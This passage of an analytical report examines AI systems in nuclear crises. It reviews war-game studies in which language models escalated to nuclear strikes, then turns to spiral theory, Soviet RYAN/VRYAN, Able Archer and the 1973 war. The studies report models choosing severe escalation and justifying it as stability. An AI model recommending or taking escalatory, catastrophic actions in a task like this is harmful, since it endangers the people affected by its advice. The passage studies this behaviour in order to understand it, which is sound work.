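*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found much calmer models. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus on four exercises written for university students. Three concerned international tensions in the Middle East, in the Arctic, and between the United States, China and Taiwan, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States.

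The models received the same background reading and menus as the students. In each round they chose one economic, one security and one political action for every country or organization, and explained each choice. The most common main reason was stability and de-escalation, given in 34–38% of explanations, depending on the model. Economic reasons came next, followed by cooperation with allies and institutions. The models rarely argued in openly adversarial terms.

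All six models, however, chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe, so part of the increase may come from how the exercises developed. The first-round figures also appear to include the wildfire exercise, which had no second round and probably offered milder choices.

The models' explanations are a poor guide to how dangerous their actions were. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label the reasons, and defined stability and de-escalation to include deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power. A model that defended a naval exercise as deterrence could therefore be labelled as seeking stability. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 similarly described its series of nuclear strikes as "controlled".

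The models also faced no pressure from a rival in the exercise, because a single prompt asked each model for every country's decisions in both rounds. But the students discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices. The best models agreed with the students on just over half of the first-round decisions, but no model agreed with them on more than a third of the second-round decisions.

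The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Payne measured how far models escalated against a rival, while the finding about stability concerns how models justified their choices in an exercise with no rival. The same GPT-5.2 model could produce both results.

### Reducing escalation with simple instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small model they expected to escalate quickly because it had little safety training. The game scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

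The researchers tried two kinds of change: lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and adding a few lines to the roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran ten simulations for each version.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
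| Asked for a strategy that balances goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked for de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had little effect, but asking it to work out how to de-escalate cut the escalation score by more than half. That request also eliminated nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten unmodified simulations. Even with the request, the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

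Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is weak because they tested one small model in one scenario. Their score also ignores whether a country achieved its goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would score very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model because of its restraint.

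If a sentence or two can halve a model's escalation score, a different sentence might raise it. An official who asks only for "decisive options" could get more aggressive advice than a colleague who asks the same model how to calm things down.

### Why models escalate in some games

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think nobody yet knows why models escalate in these games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes their own game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, which have a long-running border dispute.

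In the first version, AI players avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not name the models. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players initially set their own goals, and they could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson suspect that the fixed goal caused the escalation but say their runs cannot prove it.

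| Study | Whom the models played | Available actions | Goals and pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, all run by one model | 27 | National goals; three different starting situations | All five models escalated in some form |
| Payne | Two rivals | 30 | Territory decides the winner; deadlines in 12 games | 20 of 21 games reached the level for tactical nuclear use |
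| Solopova and colleagues | Every country or organization in the exercise | 3–6 for each decision | No independent opponent | Talk of stability, but more severe actions in the second round |
| Elbaum and Panter | Eight countries, all run by one model | 27 | National goals; neutral start | Simple changes cut escalation by up to 57% |
| League and Dawson | Two rivals | Any move | Players' own goals, then a fixed goal for Red | Escalation to nuclear use only with the fixed goal |

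Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those discussions.

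Models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened. But training text alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in some games and aggressive in others. The training text may supply arguments for escalation that a model uses only when the situation seems to warrant them.

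Payne suggests that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI.

Scenario wording is another possible explanation. Payne warned in one prompt that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another told leaders facing the destruction of their regime that they had to consider all options. A model that refuses to make concessions given these prompts may simply be following its instructions. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often wrote that its unpredictability was a useful tool. However, every model played both leaders, and the models still differed.

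A menu of actions may affect choices by suggesting moves. A third of the actions on Payne's ladder involved nuclear weapons, so the models were given nuclear options every turn, whereas League and Dawson's players had to come up with the idea themselves. But the menu cannot be the whole explanation, since the models never chose any of the concessions on Payne's list.

The scoring in Payne's game rewarded escalation more directly. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack on the same turn. The models could not see the values of the actions, but they could see who was gaining territory. A nuclear strike on the last turn was therefore often a good way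 to win, although it would be a catastrophe for a real leader.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one unchanging version of a model, varying whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. This would separate two of the possible causes, but not the effects of deadlines or frightening language, and it would tell us about only one model.

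### Playing a leader and advising one

Panda and Reddie argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Learning about models is useful for studying AI advice, but these games leave out the person who receives the advice.

A model playing a leader has to act every turn, usually by picking from a list that researchers wrote, whereas an adviser can offer several options, explain the risks or recommend waiting for more information. A model that chose a nuclear threat in a game might have listed a telephone call first if asked for five possible responses. Menu-based games also can't show which options a model would fail to think of, which matters most for how its advice would affect a leader's options. Free-form games are better for this, but they still record only the chosen move, not the alternatives.

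A model may answer differently when it plays a leader than when it advises one. Payne's prompts gave each leader a biography, a reputation and a fear of looking weak, so some of the aggression may come from the model playing that character convincingly. A prompt asking for advice would probably not ask the model to play a character.

A person would also decide whether to act on the model's suggestion. That person might reject it, as the West Point cadets often did even when the AI was right. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could instead come to rely on a model so heavily that it effectively makes the decisions. Games without human players cannot show which is more likely.

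The findings most likely to apply to a model used as an adviser are that models differ and that the wording of a prompt affects their choices, because an adviser also works from a prompt. Elbaum and Panter cite a comparison of seven models in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching models could therefore make the advice more aggressive, as well as change the slant of the summaries. The rankings will soon be out of date, though. The most recent models named in these studies are the six that Solopova and colleagues tested, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his three soon.

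In a better test, researchers would give a model the same crisis briefing with and without a deadline, ask it for several responses, and count how many involve force, delay or diplomacy. People could then decide with or without the model's list. Researchers could run this test in war games like those described in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, in which human participants use AI assistants.

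## How responding to the worst case drives escalation

A leader who reasonably fears being caught unprepared can start an escalation if the government across the border has the same fear. This can happen even if the leader doesn't want war and has no aggressive adviser, human or machine.

Decision-makers make a *worst-case reading* when they treat an ambiguous act as the most dangerous thing it could be. In the hypothetical case of the two brigades, the president mistook an exercise for an attack and sent two divisions, and the neighbour saw the divisions as a threat and sent reinforcements. In a *spiral* like this one, each side reads the other's precaution as a threat and responds with another precaution.

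### Why a small chance of attack can justify an alert

A warning system can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* warns of a threat that isn't there, and a *miss* is a failure to warn of one that is. Call the cost of a needless alert F, and the extra cost of meeting an attack unprepared M. If the chance of an attack is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pM, and alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Alerting is therefore the cheaper choice when

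p > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. A leader who is 98% sure that no attack is coming should still alert the army, because the remaining 2% chance of an attack is above the threshold. The leader can reach this conclusion without panic or bias.

When the threshold is this low, a small distortion in a briefing can change the decision. A summary that raised the president's estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 2% would put it above the threshold, although an attack would seem very unlikely at either estimate.

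However, the formula leaves out the adversary's reaction. Suppose a needless alert has a 2% chance of provoking a war as harmful as M. That adds almost 2F to the alert's expected harm and raises the threshold to about 2.9%, so the leader with an estimate of 2% should now hold back. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more an alert frightens the other side, the stronger the evidence a leader should want before ordering one.

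### How two cautious states frighten each other

Suppose two countries, A and B, both use the 1% threshold and ignore this extra harm. A's estimate that B will attack reaches 2%, so A alerts its forces. B had put the chance of an attack by A at 0.5%, but it thinks a hostile A would be four times as likely to alert its forces as a peaceful one. B therefore multiplies the odds by four, from 0.5:99.5 to 2:99.5. That is a probability of about 2%, so B alerts its forces too. A then applies the same factor to B's alert, and its estimate rises from 2% to about 7.5%.

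If each side keeps taking further precautions and keeps reading the other's in the same way, the estimates climb quickly.

| Step | A's estimate that B will attack | B's estimate that A will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 0.5% |
| A alerts | 2% | 2% |
| B alerts | 7.5% | 2% |
| A takes a second precaution | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| B takes a second precaution | 25% | 7.4% |
| A takes a third precaution | 25% | 24% |
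| B takes a third precaution | 57% | 24% |

By the end, A thinks an attack more likely than not, although neither country has planned one.

A's mistake is to treat B's alert as unprompted. A factor of four might be right for an unprompted alert if 80% of hostile states and 20% of peaceful ones would order one. But once A has alerted its own forces, a peaceful B would probably do the same. If 95% of hostile states and 90% of peaceful ones would respond that way, the factor is only about 1.06, and A's estimate should rise from 2% to 2.1%. B's alert is mostly a response to A's, so it adds little information, like a second warning system that repeats the first one's errors.

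B's use of the factor is easier to defend, because B had done nothing to provoke A. But A went on alert over a suspicion of only 2%, as any cautious state might, so B may be overreacting too.

An AI system that scores an adversary's readiness could easily make A's mistake. It would count B's alert as a sign of attack unless it also had a record of what A's forces had just done. The second summary in the invented case had this flaw. It listed the neighbour's reinforcements as further evidence without mentioning the two divisions that had prompted them.

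The corrected 2.1% covers only an attack that B had already planned. B might now attack out of fear, and A has to take that possibility seriously.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational leaders could fall victim to their expectations of each other. The later book version (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

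Schelling found that these fears do not compound into an attack when both players are perfectly rational. In one of his models, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, even when it has decided not to attack.

| Chance that each side attacks irrationally | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
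|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

When each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both do better by holding back. Both know this, so their worries about each other's worries don't add to the danger. At 80%, both attack at once. The danger stays at its starting level until either side's chance of an irrational attack passes 50%, then jumps to certainty, because the other side now has a reason to strike in self-defence and both know it.

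A gradual build-up can happen only if the players can make mistakes. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot without meaning to, which makes the burglar more nervous, and so on. Schelling argued that a warning system can have the same effect on a government, even a calm one. When the danger of attack grows, it makes sense for the government to act on weaker evidence. It then misses fewer real attacks but is more likely to launch its own attack over a false alarm. This puts its adversary in more danger, so the adversary makes the same adjustment.

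Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that for every point by which one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises, the other raises its own by half a point. If some outside event raises A's chance by one point, the process ends with A 1.3 points higher and B 0.7 points higher. If each reacts with nine-tenths of a point, A ends up 5.3 points higher. If each matches the other in full, the increases never settle. (The numbers are again invented, but the condition is Schelling's: the two reactions multiplied together must come to less than one.)

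An alert enemy can also give a government some reason to become more careful, because a mistaken attack on that enemy is less likely to succeed.

Both sides in the model would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could easily check that the other had done so. Sensitivity depends partly on how long people will wait to be sure, which a foreign inspector cannot see. An inspector would also be unable to see the confidence score at which software alerts a commander. Schelling also warned that a technical improvement in warning is not always stabilizing, because its owner may respond by choosing a setting that makes an attack in response to a false alarm more likely.

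His model concerns attacks, while most precautions in a crisis are much less drastic. A needless alert does much less harm than a needless strike, but leaders also order alerts on much weaker evidence.

### Jervis's spiral model and the different kinds of spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis focused on leaders who misunderstand each other's fears, unlike Schelling's players. The spiral model in his *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes states that could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Leaders who know that they mean no harm tend to assume that the other side knows it too. They therefore see no innocent reason for the other side's precautions, and they respond with threats that make the situation worse.

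Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, and concessions encourage it. The usual example of a spiral is the First World War, and the usual example of failed deterrence is the Second. The models imply opposite policies, so a leader who applies the wrong one can cause the war they are trying to prevent. For example, a show of force that would stop an aggressor may provoke a state that is only frightened.

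In *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of MIT teaching notes, Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of. Van Evera classifies spirals by cause because different causes need different remedies.

Some spirals involve no misunderstanding. A state knows that its precaution threatens its neighbour and will probably provoke a hostile reply, but it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera prefers to call this a security dilemma. Other spirals begin because a state wrongly believes that threats make people give way. When the threatened state resists, the first state decides that it was too mild and makes stronger threats. A state can also harm an interest it does not know the other side has, and then regard the angry response as unprovoked. Van Evera's example is the American advance towards the Yalu river in 1950, when Washington did not realize that China considered it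 vital to keep American forces away from the river.

The president in the invented case could be in any of these positions. If the president understands that the two divisions will alarm the neighbour but has no other way to hold the river, a more balanced summary may not change the decision. If the president has never considered how the neighbour will see the divisions, one sentence about it could make a large difference. AI summaries should therefore matter more in spirals caused by a misunderstanding, though this is an untested inference from Van Evera's categories.

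### When a third party provokes both sides

Sometimes a third party wants the two sides to frighten each other. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* presents a formal model of how the third party can do this using only words.

The leaders of countries A and B simultaneously choose to act aggressively or peacefully. Leaders differ in how averse they are to aggression, and neither knows how averse the other is. A few would always be aggressive and a few always peaceful, but the moderates in between want to match the other side. A hawkish extremist in country A knows how averse A's leader is to aggression, and wants that leader to be aggressive and B's leader to be peaceful. Everybody knows what the extremist wants. He can make a public statement before the leaders choose.

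The extremist provokes only when A's leader is a weak moderate, who would stay peaceful if left alone but will turn aggressive if B looks dangerous. B's leader therefore takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to become aggressive. Unless B's leader is peaceful in all circumstances, B becomes aggressive too. A's leader expects this and becomes aggressive, so both leaders predict each other correctly but end up worse off.

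To see the size of the effect, suppose that a leader loses 6 by staying peaceful against an aggressor and gains 2 by being aggressive towards a peaceful rival. Suppose also that being aggressive makes each leader lose an amount that only that leader knows, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

| Situation | Chance that A is aggressive | Chance that B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| There is no extremist | 33% | 33% |
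| The extremist stays silent | 38% | 35% |
| The extremist provokes | 100% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, the extremist provokes only about 10% of the time, but his existence lowers the overall chance that both leaders choose peace from 44% to 36%. Even his silence does some harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not a weak moderate. Weak moderates would have been peaceful if left alone, so ruling them out makes A look more dangerous on average.

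Baliga and Sjöström also identify conditions in which provocation does not work. If leaders tend to back down when they expect aggression, as in a game of chicken, provoking B into aggression would make A more peaceful, so a hawkish extremist gains nothing. A pacifist can then influence events by making A back down, though this also makes B bolder. The extremist also has no reason to provoke B if A's leader has already made up his mind, because that would only make B more hostile. If the extremist does not know what A's leader is like, he may misjudge and leave a peaceful A facing an aggressive B, which is more likely when tension is low.

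In the basic model, the leaders can also ignore everything the extremist says, and if each expects the other to do so, his words have no effect. Ignoring him becomes harder once they have begun to react. Each leader wants the other to calm down, whether or not he plans to be peaceful himself, so his promise to be peaceful proves little. A leader may also lose support at home by seeming weak, and if that loss is big enough, leaders in the model can no longer ignore the provocation.

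Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their model with real events, including the militant attack on India's parliament in December 2001, after which India mobilized for war and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. This episode fits the model but does not test it. Studies they cite on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict suggest that the two sides react differently. Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, whereas Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

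A deepfake could replace the extremist's provocation only to a limited extent. In the model, a provocation is persuasive because B believes the sender knows A's leader well. B learns nothing about that leader from an anonymous video once people know it is fake, but while B believes it is genuine, B may react as it would to a real provocation. A confidential AI summary fits the model even less well, because the extremist's message works only if each leader knows that the other has heard it.

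### Johnson's feedback loops

Johnson's idea of synthetic foresight concerns AI-generated scenarios. Johnson thinks these scenarios could drive an escalatory spiral even if no one is trying to provoke one. One side takes a simulated attack as a sign that a real one is near and raises its readiness. The other side sees this, perhaps through its own AI system, and responds. The first side's system then records the response as evidence that its scenario was right.

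He expects the loop to start more easily if planners already focus on worst cases, because they will raise alert levels or prepare to launch on warning. Bureaucracy could then keep the loop going. Once a military has written an AI-generated scenario into its contingency plans, officers may treat it as a standard assumption and forget that it began as one of many imagined futures.

His fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028 illustrates the loop. After the American system Starfire estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes, the Americans raise their alert level, move nuclear-capable aircraft to hardened airfields and send more forces to the region. Chinese commanders think the Americans are preparing to destroy their leadership and nuclear command. Their own system estimates a 91% chance of an American strike within 48 hours and recommends getting missiles ready. China mobilizes its missile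 brigades, and Starfire's estimate rises to 95%. The Americans dismiss analysts who urge caution as "human noise".

The change from 82% to 95% implies that Starfire treats the mobilization as about four times as likely if China had been planning to strike as if it had not. (This calculation uses the story's figures but is not Johnson's.) Four happens to be the factor that A wrongly applied to B's alert in the two-country example. China mobilized because American forces had moved, so the mobilization is weak evidence of what China intended before. A system that took this into account would have kept its estimate close to 82%.

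In a second story, set in 2029, an Indian system reports a 74% chance that Pakistan is preparing a nuclear signal. An analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise and that nobody has fitted warheads to missiles. India still disperses some of its forces, and Pakistan's system then reports an 81% chance that India is preparing to strike first.

Both stories are fiction, so their percentages are not evidence of how real systems behave. Johnson also uses a real event to show how software could misread an adversary's intentions. In 2025, Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar with an attack designed to avoid casualties. Johnson says human analysts recognized the restraint. He suspects that an AI system might have classed the attack simply as aggression, but he does not test this.

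### RYAN and Able Archer

The closest historical test of these ideas is RYAN, a Soviet intelligence operation that involved a computer, though not AI. It looked for signs of a nuclear missile attack that Soviet leaders feared from the West. RYAN was originally the KGB's code name for the attack itself, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is a detailed American account based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The government declassified it in 2015 with some passages still blacked out.

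In the early 1980s, the KGB gave top priority to looking for political and military signs that the United States and NATO were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB's office in the United States created a large unit for this work, and Czechoslovak intelligence also took part. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, and the historian Christopher Andrew later published instructions sent to the London office in 1983. Moscow told its officers to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, watch blood-donor centres and look out for the mass slaughter of cattle.

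A government might work late and collect blood because it is preparing for nuclear war, or because it has a budget to finish and too few blood donors. According to Gordievsky, officers passed on alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then became more alarmed and asked for more. If he is right, a feedback loop was running inside the Soviet government before the Americans did anything in response.

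The United States may have accidentally added to Soviet fears of a pre-emptive attack. The FBI noted that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had handed over material that Soviet analysts could have interpreted as a sign of plans for such an attack.

In 1979, the KGB also began using a computer model called VRYAN. The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100, using 40,000 weighted pieces of data. These reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

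| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

VRYAN's users assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they took a fall in the Soviet score as a rise in the danger of attack, even though VRYAN did not detect preparations for one. Slow Soviet economic growth could have produced the same warning, whatever Washington intended. More data would have made the score more accurate but would not have tested whether superiority would make the United States more likely to strike.

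The board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But it could not establish how much the scores influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence that the leadership had based contingency plans on them.

Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm. In late 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe. Their range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres. By Soviet calculations, a first strike on Moscow would now come with only about eight minutes' warning. The Soviets were also taking precautions that an American planner could have found just as threatening. Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of receiving an order. By the mid-1980s they could launch within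 20 minutes.

In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviets put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and took military and intelligence measures that American officials had previously seen only in real crises.

At this stage of the two-country example, A raises its estimate and takes another precaution, but the Americans did not do this. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against responding, and the Soviet activity ended when the exercise did, on 11 November. The board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them what the changes in Soviet behaviour might mean.

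People still disagree about how dangerous this was. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and described Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board later called these estimates overconfident. It found that the analysts had little information about Soviet leaders' intentions and had explained away facts that did not fit. It believed that the fear had been real and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

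Soviet documents support the first half of that judgment. The National Security Archive (2018) published records showing that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of NATO's autumn exercises. The second half is more controversial. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* argues that the world came close to nuclear war without Washington realizing it. Other scholars deny that Able Archer almost led to nuclear war, and the National Security Archive quotes a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis".

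The evidence that some Soviet leaders were afraid is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they came close to attacking. The board called its account plausible but did not claim to have settled the matter. The episode partly supports the theory of spirals. The Soviets assumed the worst, their collectors looked for confirmation, and a score seemed to provide it. They responded to a NATO exercise with an alert, but the process stopped there because the Americans gave them nothing further to respond to.

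The board also used worst-case reasoning to argue for restraint. It wanted analysts to estimate how likely each explanation of Soviet behaviour was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. If Washington wrongly believed that Soviet leaders were frightened, it would probably not do anything that raised the risk of war, but if it wrongly dismissed their fear, it might hold a provocative exercise at the worst possible time. Worst-case planning that considers only an enemy attack therefore leaves out the danger of provoking a frightened opponent.

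### When the threat is real

Sometimes troops gathering at a border are preparing to attack. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, starting a war in which more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died. Israeli intelligence had seen Egyptian forces gathering along the Suez Canal and Syrian forces opposite the Golan Heights. Its analysts thought the Egyptians were holding an exercise, which is what Egypt wanted them to think. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, found that the analysts had held too stubbornly to a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

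In the invented case, last autumn's exercise was a good reason to doubt that an attack was coming. In 1973, Egypt used military exercises to create this kind of doubt before it attacked Israel. An AI system trained on data from earlier Egyptian exercises might have mistaken the preparations for another exercise, as Israeli analysts did, but given an estimate that looked more precise.

Israel had also raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 after similar warnings, although its intelligence chief thought war unlikely. No attack came, which made him look right and made the next warning easier to discount. Yet an alert may persuade the enemy to wait, so that a correct warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy.

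The Israeli estimates were also too vague to compare with the alert threshold. A leader who would lose 99 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm needs to know whether the probability of war is above 1%. Analysts who call war "unlikely" may be giving an honest opinion, but the word could mean a probability above or below 1%.

Leaders who expect the worst do not have to choose the most extreme response. When a well-placed source warned that war would start the next day, Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up of reserves but refused to strike first, partly because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it seemed to have started the war.

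### Telling a spiral from a justified response

A precaution is justified if the adversary would probably have attacked anyway and the protection is worth the alarm it causes, but it adds to a spiral of escalation if the adversary is acting mainly from fear of such precautions. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these situations, and they support different conclusions about 1983 and 1973.

| Evidence | Able Archer, 1983 | October 1973 |
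|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The Soviet air forces went on alert during a NATO exercise | Egypt and Syria massed their forces before Israel called up its reserves |
| Type of preparation | Aircraft on alert could have defended or attacked | Egypt brought bridging equipment up to the canal, which it needed for crossing |
| Reaction when the other side held back | The alert ended with the exercise | The attack went ahead |

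During a crisis, it is harder to tell whether an adversary is hostile or afraid. An attacker can present its preparations as an exercise, and a frightened state may prepare to strike first, which looks the same as aggression and can be just as deadly. Waiting to see what the adversary does provides information, but a state that waits may lose M if the threat is real. An adversary may also have hostile plans and still be afraid.

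Which side appears to have acted first depends on where the count begins. In 1983 Soviet leaders could point to NATO's new missiles and the American military build-up, and American leaders could point to the invasion of Afghanistan and the Soviet missiles already aimed at Europe. Over a period of days, a shared timeline of both sides' movements would make the order clearer, and software could help compile one. American officials had no such timeline in 1983. Many told the board that they could not match their own forces' secret activities with Soviet moves that might have been a response. Commanders also had wide freedom in how they exercised their forces.

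## Why escalation is hard to interrupt once it has begun

Suppose the defence attaché in the invented case calls that evening to say he has confirmed the exercise. By then both countries have moved troops to the border. Neither government wants a war, and each could still pull back. Most of the reasons they might not are older than AI, but AI summaries could strengthen several of them.

### Unequal blame

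If an adviser dismisses a warning and the attack comes, the public may blame the adviser for a national disaster. An unnecessary alert is usually forgotten within weeks. Advisers therefore have a personal reason to recommend action on weaker evidence than the country's interests justify. Suppose an alert makes sense for the country when the chance of attack is above 10%. An adviser who expects 99 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm would recommend an alert when the chance is above 1%.

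Israel's experience in 1973 fits this pattern. No senior officer lost his job over the needless alert that spring, but after the surprise attack in October, the Agranat Commission recommended removing both the army's chief of staff and the head of military intelligence.

People who raise false alarms are sometimes blamed for them. Hawaii dismissed the employee who sent a false missile warning in 2018, and the head of his agency resigned. American intelligence agencies were criticized for years for reporting, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. False alarms probably draw the least blame, compared with missed threats, when they lead only to a minor precaution. They may also draw less blame in an escalatory spiral, because the adversary's reaction seems to confirm the warning and nobody finds out that it was false.

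An AI system could add to the imbalance by leaving a record. Investigators could later ask why an adviser ignored an 80% score, even if the score had deserved little weight. The same record could protect an adviser who had written down the contrary evidence. These are inferences, and no study has measured either effect.

### The option that is easiest to defend

In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin describe a related problem called the *prominence effect*. A leader may have to weigh national security against the lives of foreign civilians, with no common unit for comparing them. Slovic and Lin argue that people often avoid such comparisons by ranking their goals and choosing whatever best serves the top one. In decisions about force, security usually ranks first because it is the easiest goal to defend to others.

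Slovic and Lin compare prominence to a spotlight, which leaves other considerations at the edge of the leader's attention or outside it. In their account, the leader pays little or no attention to the civilians, rather than considering them and deciding that they matter less. Slovic and Lin think this helps explain the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where protecting American troops was the prominent goal.

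In the invented case, recalling the divisions would leave the river crossings exposed. The president could explain in one sentence why the divisions should stay, but the argument for recalling them depends on what the neighbour fears and how it might react.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) tested related ideas with 2,957 American adults. They read about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which in most versions of the scenario would prevent all further American military deaths. Half read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and half read that it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again from a list that included both bombs.

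| Options offered | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Ground war, or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% |
| Ground war, or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% |
| Ground war, or either strike | 40% in total, of which 5.1% chose the larger strike |

In the first round, support for a strike barely fell when it would kill twenty times as many people, as one would expect if participants were focused on the troops. Support also grew with the number of American deaths the strike would prevent, and it was lower when the article mentioned political opposition to the war instead of troop losses.

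But about 70% of the participants in the first round chose to continue the ground war, so protecting troops was not the deciding factor for most of them. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and Peterson (2025) asked people to explain their choices in a similar problem and found ten patterns of reasoning, including deterrence, saving lives, national security and retaliation. This variety suggests that no single value dominates everyone's thinking, although people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying a decision they made on simpler grounds. All of these participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they faced no enemy or deadline.

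The second round is evidence against the idea that more options will make leaders more careful. The option to kill 2 million people made killing 100,000 look moderate, and total support for nuclear use rose. An AI system that added an extreme option to a list could likewise make a less extreme one look moderate.

The prominence effect can also favour restraint. Slovic has used it to explain why American governments have been slow to intervene against genocide and other mass killing. Early in Syria's civil war, Barack Obama acknowledged the humanitarian interests there but said his "bottom line" was American security. The effect should therefore drive escalation only when restraint seems to threaten security, as it usually does after a warning of attack.

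In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) extend the argument to AI. They expect AI to deliver warnings, images and reports faster than people can digest them, which would leave even less attention for remote consequences such as famine and ruined agriculture. More accurate information would not solve this, because the survey participants had explicit casualty estimates and still gave them little weight. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects missile launchers moving during an exercise, and the danger comes from how a worried official interprets the movement. The surveys did not involve AI, so they do not directly test this extension of the argument.

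### Dissent against a number

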